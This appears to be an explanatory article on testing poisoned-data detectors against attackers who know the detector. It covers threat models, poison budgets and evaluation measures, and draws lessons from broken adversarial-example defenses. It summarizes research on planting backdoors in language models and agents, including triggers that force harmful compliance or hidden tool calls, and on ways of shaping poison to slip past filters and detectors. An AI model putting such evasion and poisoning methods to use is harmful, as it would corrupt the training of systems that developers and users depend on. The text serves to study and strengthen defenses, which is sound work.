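# Testing Poisoned-Data Detectors Against Attackers Who Know the Detector

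## Poisoned-data detectors and the measures used to test them

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training samples so that a machine-learning model learns a behavior the attacker wants. Anyone who trains on outside data (web pages, user submissions, third-party datasets) runs this risk, and the attacker may only need to open a user account to add a sample. A common defense is a poisoned-data detector, or filter, which scores each training sample for signs of tampering and removes those past a threshold. Removing these samples and training on the rest is called data sanitization.

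### A spam filter as an example

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, learns from labeled mail how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message. An organization might retrain it every week on all the mail its staff receive, so anyone who can email the staff can contribute training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) analyzed how an outsider could use this access to attack the filter.

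Their attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. These messages really are unsolicited, so they go into training with the label "spam", and that label is correct. Every ordinary word in them picks up some spam score, and legitimate mail containing those words starts to go astray. With a list of 90,000 common words taken from Usenet postings, attack messages amounting to 1% of the training mail made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of the good mail. (The 1% counts messages. Counted in words the attack is enormous: at 2% of the messages, it held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset.)

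A second version of the attack aims to block a particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer might send the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. In the experiment, even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages.

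Nelson and colleagues also built a detector, Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small spam filter with and without the suspect message, counts the extra mistakes on held-out mail, and rejects the message if it does clear harm. In a small trial, it caught every message from the broad, dictionary-style attack and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not tell the narrow attack's messages from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter classifies one future email, which is not in the held-out set. A detection rate therefore means little unless the attack is named.

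### What the attacker wants

The dictionary attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Security researchers call such attacks indiscriminate attacks, or availability attacks. The victim has a fair chance of noticing because the model visibly stops working. The attack on the rival's bid is a targeted attack, which makes the model go wrong on a chosen input but behave normally on others.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the usual image version, the attacker stamps a small patch onto some training pictures and labels them all as one class, say "truck". The trained model then classifies ordinary pictures well but classifies any picture with the patch as a truck. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran this attack with 150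 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset. The trigger worked on 99.9% of test images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, a drop that would be hard to notice. In clean-label attacks, every altered sample keeps its correct label, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the poisoning.

### The detector in four steps

Most filters fit a template that *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) sets out. Let $D_c$ be the clean training data and $D_p$ the poison. The attacker may add poison equal to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data's size, so $|D_p| = \epsilon |D_c|$. The defender receives the mixture $D = D_c \cup D_p$ without knowing which samples are poisoned, and then does the following.

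1. Fit the detector's parameters on the mixture: $\beta = B(D)$. If the detector works by distance to the class average, $\beta$ is simply the average of each class.
2. Give each sample, with features $x$ and label $y$, a score $s_\beta(x, y)$. Higher means more suspicious.
3. Remove every sample whose score reaches the threshold $\tau_y$, which may differ by class. What remains is the sanitized set $D_{san}$.
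4. Train the model on $D_{san}$.

In their experiments, Koh and colleagues let the attacker add poisoned points numbering at most 3% of the training set, and they set the threshold to discard the most suspicious 5% of each class. Such a threshold discards 5% even if the data contains no poison.

The defender fits the detector on data that already contains the poison, since a defender with a complete clean copy would train on that copy and need no filter. The attacker therefore has some influence over what counts as normal, and how much depends on the detector. A class average barely moves when 3% of the data is poison, and a single sample far enough out to shift it would itself fail the distance test. A detector that looks for isolated points is much easier to mislead, because an attacker can place half a dozen poisoned samples side by side, so that each has the others for neighbors however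 far they lie from the rest of the data. Ordinary anomaly detection doesn't account for this coordination because it assumes that anomalies arise independently, as measurement errors do.

### What different detectors look for

These filters are all based on the idea that poison indistinguishable from clean data would not change the model much, so effective poison must differ from clean data somewhere. Each family of detectors reflects a different guess about where that difference appears.

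The simplest detector scores a sample by its distance from the class center, $s_\beta(x,y) = \lVert x - \beta_y \rVert_2$, where $\beta_y$ is the average of class $y$. A variant that Koh and colleagues call the slab defense measures distance only along the line joining the two class centers, assuming that this is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart. Nearest-neighbor detectors score a sample by the distance to its $k$-th closest neighbor in the training set (Koh and colleagues used $k = 5$). Low-rank projection assumes that clean data lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface in feature space. The detector fits that surface to the clean and poisoned data together and scores each sample by its distance from the surface.

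Training-loss detectors train a model on all the data, then remove the samples it fits badly. They assume that poison is hard to learn, and this assumption can fail completely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in language-model fine-tuning data in which the poisoned examples had lower loss than the clean ones. On two of the three tasks, nearly every poisoned example had lower loss than every clean one, so a filter for high loss would have removed clean data and kept the poison. Removing low-loss samples instead would catch this attack, but the defender would have to know in advance whether the poison has higher or lower loss than the clean data.

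Detectors for deep networks often examine the network's internal features (also called its latent representation), the long list of numbers that its inner layers compute from each input. When a network is trained on backdoored data, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class tend to form two separate groups in that feature space. The defender trains a network on the mixed data, runs a cluster analysis on each class, and removes the group that looks suspicious. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, three standard baselines, all rely on this separation.

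Language-model judges are the newest family of detectors. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, in two passes. It first goes through 1,000 samples and lists suspicious themes, then checks the samples against the list and removes the matches. They also ran an oracle version, in which the judge received information a real defender would lack, namely a full description of the attack and its target. An oracle filter can't be used in practice, but it gives an idea of the best a filter of that kind could do.

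Some detectors combine several signals. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) computes six features for each image-text pair in a training set, including measures of repeated phrases and of mismatches between the image's neighbors and the caption's neighbors. Its filter starts from the samples that rank near the top on several features at once.

### Four measures

Evaluations of these filters mostly report four numbers. The table uses invented counts for a training set of 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned with a backdoor, and for a test of the model after filtering and retraining.

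| What the tester counts (invented figures) | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples the filter removes | 90 of 100 | True-positive rate (TPR): 90% |
| Clean samples the filter removes | 495 of 9,900 | False-positive rate (FPR): 5% |
| Test inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's answer | 620 of 1,000 | Attack success rate (ASR): 62% |
| Ordinary test inputs the model gets right | 910 of 1,000 | Clean accuracy: 91% |

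Qi and colleagues call the TPR the elimination rate and the FPR the sacrifice rate, and Li and colleagues call them Poison Recall and Clean FPR. An attack on overall accuracy has no trigger to test, so the natural measure of its success is the rise in the model's error on ordinary inputs.

TPR and FPR have to be read together, because a filter that deletes the whole dataset has a TPR of 100%. Testers therefore often fix the FPR, commonly at 5%, and measure the TPR at that setting. Even at a 5% FPR, most of what the filter deletes can be clean, as with 495 of the 585 deletions in the table. Random deletion provides a baseline, since deleting 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of the poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a filter for unusual-looking text, which scores inputs by how badly a small language model predicts them, did worse than chance on one task,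 catching 2.80% of the poison at a 5% FPR.

A high TPR does not guarantee a low ASR, which is what the defender cares about. In the clearest case, reported by Qi and colleagues, Spectral Signatures removed 63.5% of the poison from one backdoor attack and 62.9% from another, but after retraining, the first backdoor worked 1.1% of the time and the second 96.4%. The ASR depends on whether enough poison survives for the attack to work, and for some attacks very little is enough. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter removed 99.0% of the poison but left 54 samples, in a setting where a few dozen raise the ASR sharply. Li and colleagues' own filter removed 91% of the poison from an attack named ToxicTextCLIP, yet the ASR went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

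A low ASR can also mislead if the attack never worked. One of the 19 attack configurations in the *TraceGuard* experiments succeeded 0.02% of the time without a filter, and *TraceGuard* rightly treats it as a control rather than counting it as an attack the filter stopped. Any ASR measured after filtering should be reported with the ASR without filtering.

On a dataset with no poison, TPR is undefined and there is no attack success to measure, so only FPR and clean accuracy remain. Such a test can still reveal false positives. *GradSentry* (2026) reports that clustering filters may put clean samples in an "abnormal" group even when the dataset contains no poison.

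### Static and adaptive attacks

All four numbers depend on the attack the tester chose, and most of all on whether that attack takes the detector into account. A static attack is fixed in advance, usually in an earlier paper, and the tester runs it unchanged. The standard definition of the alternative, an adaptive attack, comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a finished model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model (the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change).

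Tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a paper on defenses for AI agents that browse the web, distinguishes between non-adaptive and adaptive attackers in a way that carries over easily to poisoned-data detectors. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defense and uses one fixed page per attack. The adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the model's internal weights, and refines the attack separately for each defense.

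"Adaptive" describes an attack in relation to one particular defense. An attack built to beat last year's filter is a static attack when used unchanged against this year's filter. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that researchers commonly reuse an older "adaptive" attack without working out how to change it for the new defense.

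A detector's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. Koh and colleagues note that researchers develop many poisoning attacks without considering defenses, and none of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters they studied. Such a result shows only that a filter works against an attacker who does not expect one. A detector's designer can also study the published attacks and pick a feature on which their samples stand out, so a good score on those attacks partly reflects that choice. A real attacker acts after the detector is public and can look for poison that does not stand out on that feature. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way around a defense to break it, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

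Li and colleagues tested a filter on 19 static configurations, where it removed 98.4% of the poison on average, along with 5.4% of the clean data. On one of these, a backdoor with a text trigger, it removed 100% of the poison. The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of the method and let it spread the target wording over two alternative phrasings. The filter's TPR on that backdoor fell to 12.67%, and the backdoor's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

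Hiding the poison from the filter can also weaken the attack, though. For another backdoor in the same experiments, altering both images and text cut the filter's TPR to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without a filter from 87.40% to 8.07%.

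## Defining the attacker: knowledge, control and poison budget

An adaptive attacker may do anything the threat model allows, so the threat model determines how hard the test is. For a poisoned-data detector, it has to specify what the attacker knows about the detector, which parts of training they control, and how much data they can poison. Papers often give only a label such as "black-box" and a number such as "1% poison", which can describe very different attackers.

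### Three levels of knowledge

The usual levels of attacker knowledge come from work on adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied detectors that screen the inputs to a trained image classifier, and defined three adversaries. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the unprotected classifier and doesn't know a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the scheme and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

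In that setting the detector is finished before the attack begins, so an attacker with perfect knowledge can try an input on it, read the score and adjust. In poisoning, the defender fits the detector after the poison is in, giving $\beta = B(D_c \cup D_p)$ in the notation used earlier. The attacker can know the procedure $B$, which may be published, but $\beta$ also depends on every sample that other people contribute. The threshold also depends on the final dataset, even if the rule that sets it, such as "discard the most suspicious 5% of each class", is public.

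An attacker with perfect knowledge of a filter must therefore be able to work out in advance what $\beta$ would be for any poison under consideration. Koh and colleagues make this possible by giving their attacker the whole clean training set. The attacker can then choose poison that passes the current filter, refit the filter on the clean and poisoned data together, and repeat. Against filters based on class averages, an attacker who fitted the filter once, on clean data alone, did only slightly worse than one who kept refitting it. When a detector is this predictable, an attacker with limited knowledge and some similar data should do nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge.

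| | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a filter | Unaware | Knows | Knows |
| Algorithm and threshold rule | Unaware | Knows | Knows |
| Clean training data | Possibly | Has similar data | Has all of it |
| Architecture and training settings | Possibly | Usually knows | Knows |
| Random seed | No | No | Knows, on the strictest reading |
| Fitted detector and cutoff score | No | Estimates them | Can compute them for any candidate poison |

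The attacker may also know the test set. This is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who chooses a particular target. In an example from Koh and colleagues, the attacker wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website. Only the attacker knows which pages matter. For an attack on overall accuracy, it would be more realistic to assume the attacker has a sample of similar test data.

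Architecture and training settings matter most when the filter uses a network's internal features, because the attacker has to predict those features. An outsider is unlikely to know the random seed, which fixes things like the network's starting weights and the order of the data, but the seed can still determine the result. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, found that near the minimum effective amount of poison, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the seed. A tester should therefore design the poison with one set of seeds, train the victim with others, and report the spread of results.

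Some filters leave the attacker much less to estimate. For example, a language-model judge that grades each sample separately with a fixed prompt is not fitted to the dataset, so an attacker who has the prompt and can query the model can check whether a poisoned sample passes before submitting it.

### How much knowledge to assume

Carlini and Wagner begin with a strong attack that ignores the detector. A detector that fails this test will also fail against attackers who know more, because they can always use the same attack. They also run an attack with perfect knowledge of the detector. If the detector stops that attack, less informed attackers should fail as well. Testing an attacker with limited knowledge is worthwhile only if the detector stops the uninformed attacker but not the fully informed one. The same reasoning applies to poisoning if the poison budget is the same in every test.

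In Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test, the attacker trains a substitute system on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute, and then tries the result on the real system. To test a filter this way, a tester could split the clean data in two, design the poison against a filter fitted to one half, and insert it into the other.

The argument for assuming a strong attacker is that a defense should hold even against one who knows more than real attackers usually do. Koh and colleagues call this security by design, and concede that a real attacker might not have all the information they assume. But much of it is easy to get, because researchers publish filters in papers with their code, and much training data is public.

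One objection is that testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge overstates the threat, and this objection is stronger for poisoning than for adversarial examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards. The defender could use a filter that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poison, or rescan old data every year with newer filters, but a perfect-knowledge test removes this advantage.

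The defender has the advantage only if the attacker can't predict the filter, and someone who publishes a filter and recommends it to everyone can't count on that. It makes sense to test a published filter first against an attacker with perfect knowledge. If it fails, the result against an attacker with limited knowledge can be used to estimate how much protection the defender gets from keeping the data private.

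### Knowledge is not control

An attacker who controls training can, for example, change the training objective so that poisoned and clean samples get similar internal features, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. Qi and colleagues exclude such attacks and let their attacker change only a small part of the data. This is the right restriction for testing a filter, because an attacker who controlled training could switch the filter off.

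Common labels such as "black-box" blur the distinction between what attackers know and what they control. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses "black-box" for an attacker who fully controls some data sources, knows the model's architecture and training settings, and may know the defense, but has no access to the training process. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, uses the same term for someone with far less access, who might put stickers on real stop signs and hope that the altered signs end up in a training set. By its definitions, Tang and colleagues' attacker is "gray-box", a category that covers everything between the extremes. *Demon in the Variant* avoids confusion by listing the attacker's capabilities and knowledge separately, which is more useful than either label.

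Attackers who only supply data still differ in how much they control. Some can add samples but not alter existing ones, and some can choose the content but not the label. Few can choose the order in which the model trains on the samples, which can determine whether the attack works. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset used to adapt a finished language model), the attack worked best with the poison spread evenly. Poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed, because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor. A tester who picks an order that favors the attack therefore gives the attacker extra control, perhaps unintentionally.

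An attacker with very little knowledge can still be dangerous. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could only add documents to the web text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The attacker didn't know the architecture, the rest of the data or anything about the later training. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, meaning the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. However, the attacker didn't have to get past a dedicated poison filter, and 0.1% was about half a million documents.

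### Fractions, counts and class shares

The most common budget is the fraction $\epsilon = M/N$, where $M$ is the number of altered samples and $N$ is the size of the dataset. This fraction does not show how concentrated the poison is. CIFAR-100, an image dataset, has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so an attacker who poisons every image in one class has poisoned 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images in ten classes, 1% of the data is equal to a tenth of one class.

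This matters for any filter that works class by class. If the attacker has altered all 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class, a filter that discards 5% of each class can remove at most 25 of them, however good its scores are. It also matters for clean-label attacks that alter only images of the target class. On CIFAR-100, such an attack can alter at most 1% of the training set, so it cannot be tested at 2%.

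The poison budget's unit also needs to be stated. In the SpamBayes attack, the 1% of messages that were poisoned contained far more than 1% of the words. In proofs, the budget is usually the number of insertions and removals needed to turn the clean dataset into the poisoned one (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*). Altering an existing image takes one of each, so altering 150 images counts as 300 changes.

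A separate limit restricts how far each poisoned sample may move from its original, for example by capping the change to any one pixel. Two attacks that each alter 500 images are hardly comparable if one makes invisible changes and the other replaces the pictures. Koh and colleagues set no such cap and require only valid inputs, such as whole-number word counts, so their poisoned emails might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Having no cap is fair when testing an automated filter, but an attacker who expects people to read the data needs a tighter limit.

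### A near-constant number of documents

Percentage budgets imply that a larger dataset is harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models saw much more clean data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

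The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, or unpredictability. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

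The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% ASR, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For a different backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they fitted a curve to the results, with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$:

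$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

As $m$ grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero, so $n$ matters less and less. By this formula, reaching an 80% ASR takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit similar data, so the exact form deserves little weight.

Setting the poison budget as a percentage rather than a count can reverse the result of a filter test. A budget of 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would allow about 155,000 documents of average length, about 600 times as many as the attack needed. A filter with a 99% TPR would let about 1,550 of them through, and the attack would probably succeed. If the attacker had only 250 documents, the same filter would let two or three through.

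A count also lets us measure a filter by how many more documents it forces the attacker to submit. To get $m$ documents past it, the attacker has to submit about $m/(1-\text{TPR})$, so a 99% TPR raises the number from 250 to 25,000. This assumes that the TPR stays the same as the amount of poison grows, which often underestimates how many documents the attacker needs. Qi and colleagues' attack, for instance, became much easier to detect at 1,000 poisoned images. However, on a corpus this large, a filter with a 5% FPR would delete 13 billion clean tokens to find 420,000 poisoned ones.

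Some researchers estimate the effort needed to plant a given number of poisoned documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. Getting 250 documents in would take comments on 100,000 to 1 million pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. If a filter then caught 99% of the documents that arrived, the attacker would need comments on about 19 million pages, assuming the same 0.13% chance. A cheaper route is to change what appears at web addresses already on a dataset's list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or 40,000 of its 400 million image-text pairs.

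### No single number is enough

A budget of 250 poisoned documents is not always enough. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviors and did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with a more complex backdoor and then applied the kind of clean training that turns a language model into an agent. The attack succeeded on 0% of prompts at all three model sizes.

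The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning also varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall*, which varied the poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The threshold also depends on the defender's settings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues found that raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Some attacks do depend on the percentage of poisoned data, including the one that Draganov and colleagues tested against language-model judges.

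Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on only these lists, never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Other names had no effect.

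Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the poison alone can't learn whether the odd behavior goes with the name or with the task, because the name and the task always occur together. The clean lists have the task without the name, so adding them lets the model learn that the behavior goes with the name. With the dataset size fixed at 30,000, the effect was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and returned to zero when all of it was.

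A tester who trains a model on suspicious samples alone could declare dangerous poison harmless. Tests need to use the full mixture, and they should vary the amounts of poison and clean data independently, as *SilentCall* did.

### Budgets in time

Any cap on the number of samples assumes that more samples would be hard to produce. Wang and Feizi doubt this, since someone who can post online can post again, and one person can pose as many users. They propose limiting the attacker's time instead. Every sample has a birth date, the moment it became available for collection. If the first and last poisoned samples date from $t_{first}$ and $t_{last}$, and collection ends at $t_{end}$, then

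$$\tau_{earliness} = t_{end} - t_{first} + 1, \qquad \tau_{duration} = t_{last} - t_{first} + 1.$$

Suppose an attacker plants poison in March and April and data collection ends in December. The attack has an earliness of 10 months and a duration of 2 months, no matter how many samples it contains.

The scheme assumes that the attacker can't set the dates directly. This is plausible for news headlines, which Wang and Feizi used for their benchmark, because a contributor might submit a poisoned headline today but couldn't give it last year's date. The assumption would fail for the LAION-style attack if the recorded date were that of the web address rather than the content that later appeared there.

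The benchmark has 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, and the task is to predict each headline's category. Wang and Feizi's defense trains one classifier on each month's data and lets the latest 24 vote, so an attack lasting six months can corrupt at most six votes. For a sizable share of the headlines, they could prove that the prediction would stay correct against attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months before collection ended, or that lasted at most 6 to 9 months. (The task is hard. Even without an attack, the baseline classifier was right only 54% of the time.)

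This defense does no filtering, but the budget could expose a weakness in filters based on class averages, which stay stable only while poison is scarce. An attacker with one month and no limit on samples could make poison the majority of a class, and the filter might then discard the clean data as outliers. A patient attacker can instead spread a small amount of poison over years, so a test also needs a limit on quantity. Wang and Feizi note that the two kinds of budget can be combined.

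### Every sample counts

A tester can understate any of these budgets by leaving out some of the attacker's samples. Qi and colleagues' main figure of 150 poisoned images counts only the "payload", the images with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Their adaptive attacks also use helper images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. One attack uses as many helpers as payload images, and the other uses twice as many. The attacker therefore alters 300 or 450 images, which is 0.6% or 0.9% of CIFAR-10 rather than 0.3%.

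The helpers account for much of the attack's ability to evade the filter. With the first attack's payload fixed at 150 images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the payload before 150 helpers were added and 6.9% after. A fair comparison would therefore give a static attack the same total of 300 images. Tang and colleagues also count both kinds of image. The 2.1% of training data they report as contaminated includes 2% attack images and 0.1% correctly labeled "cover" images.

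The rule should cover everything the attacker adds, alters or removes, including samples that look harmless. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, every poisoned example was paired with a clean one, in which a harmful request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. A company's safety data may already contain such refusals. If it doesn't, the attacker has to supply them and the budget doubles. Similarly, Clarke and colleagues' experiment included 100,000 ordinary number lists. If the defender's dataset doesn't already contain something similar, the attacker needs 105,000 samples, not 5,000.

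## Lessons from defenses against adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. For example, changing the pixels in a photo of a truck by amounts too small to see can make a classifier call it a frog. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defenses against these attacks and then worked out why the original tests missed the problem. The attacker doesn't touch the training data, so the threat is different from poisoning, but many of the testing mistakes are the same.

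Attackers usually find these inputs by gradient descent. The gradient shows how the classifier's scores respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker nudges every pixel in the most useful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Carlini and Wagner used an attack that searches for the altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x').$$

The first term is the distortion, the distance between $x'$ and the original image $x$. The second term, $\ell$, falls as the classifier more strongly favors the attacker's target class, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. A defense can therefore help by stopping the attack or by forcing the attacker to distort the image more.

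### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, most attempts to make models classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had started trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was a second neural network, which the defender trained to tell natural images from adversarial examples made from the training images. On MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, it detected about 98% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

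To attack it with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function. Suppose the classifier gives each class $j$ a raw score $z_j(x)$, and the detector gives a score $d(x)$ that is positive when it flags the input. The merged function $G$ keeps the classifier's scores as they are and adds one more class, "adversarial", with the score

$$z_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + d(x)\big) \cdot \max_j z_j(x).$$

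$G$ gives the extra class the highest score when the detector flags an input, and otherwise gives the classifier's usual answer. Any image that $G$ assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both networks. Carlini and Wagner ran their ordinary attack on $G$ as if it were a plain classifier, and it succeeded every time. The average distortion was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier.

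Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. When Carlini and Wagner ran their limited-knowledge test on a closely related detector, 98% of the images designed to fool the attacker's substitute also fooled the defender's system, the same rate as with no defense.

On CIFAR-10, where its designers had not claimed that it worked, the detector failed even without an adaptive attack. It had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting both rates, and at least the TPR at a 1% FPR. That is stricter than the 5% FPR common in tests of poison filters, and more relevant to anyone who can't discard a twentieth of their clean data.

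Detection rates also depended heavily on which static attack was used. A detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples from two older, weaker attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tested it with their own attack, which also took no account of the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

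Some detectors relied on an accident of the data. One used the fact that adversarial MNIST images varied in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are almost always blank in MNIST but which the attack had changed slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. A poison filter could have the same flaw if it detects some quirk of the software that made the test poison, so it's worth finding out why a filter works before trusting its score.

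Another detector measured how typical an image's internal features were of its class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of an image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. The fine-tuning backdoors described earlier defeated loss filters in much the same way, because their poisoned examples had lower loss than clean ones.

### When the obvious adaptive attack fails

The strongest of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times on each input, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flagged inputs if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it as before, by adding an "adversarial" class to the classifier. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

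They then found that the attack had failed because the detector's uncertainty score was on a scale that gradient descent handled badly, so no choice of $c$ balanced the terms properly. They dropped that score from the attack and instead searched for images that many randomized copies of the network would all assign to the chosen class. If all the copies agree, the uncertainty is low and the detector doesn't flag the image. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

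A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defense survived an adaptive attack. The detector still had some value, since on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to use about five times as much distortion, although the changes remained invisible.

Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to test on more than one dataset and to release their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before attacking them.

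### Defenses that hide the gradient

Defenders then began to test against gradient-based attacks, and some new defenses appeared to resist them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. They left the adversarial examples in place but made the gradient useless for finding them, for instance by adding a step with no gradient or by randomizing the input.

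Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps from zero to one have no useful gradient. When the model was also trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under the designers' attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% against distortions of the same size, so adding thermometer encoding made the model less robust.

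The designers' own results showed that their attack with full access was poor. It lowered accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples they made on a different model, without using the defense, lowered it to 67%. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so an informed attack should do at least as well as an uninformed one.

Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of these changes. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and they dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues then averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

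Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defenses that hid gradients and partly broke the seventh. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed. Some defenses do survive a competent adaptive test, at least for the modest protection their designers claim.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

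This criticism changed how researchers tested their defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. They used well-known techniques that the original testers also had but had applied badly.

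Four pieces of their advice apply directly to poison filters.

**An attack should target the whole defense.** It should account for every step, including any preprocessing of the input. For a poison filter, the steps are fitting the detector, removing samples and retraining the model. Poison beats this defense only if it gets past the filter and still affects the retrained model.

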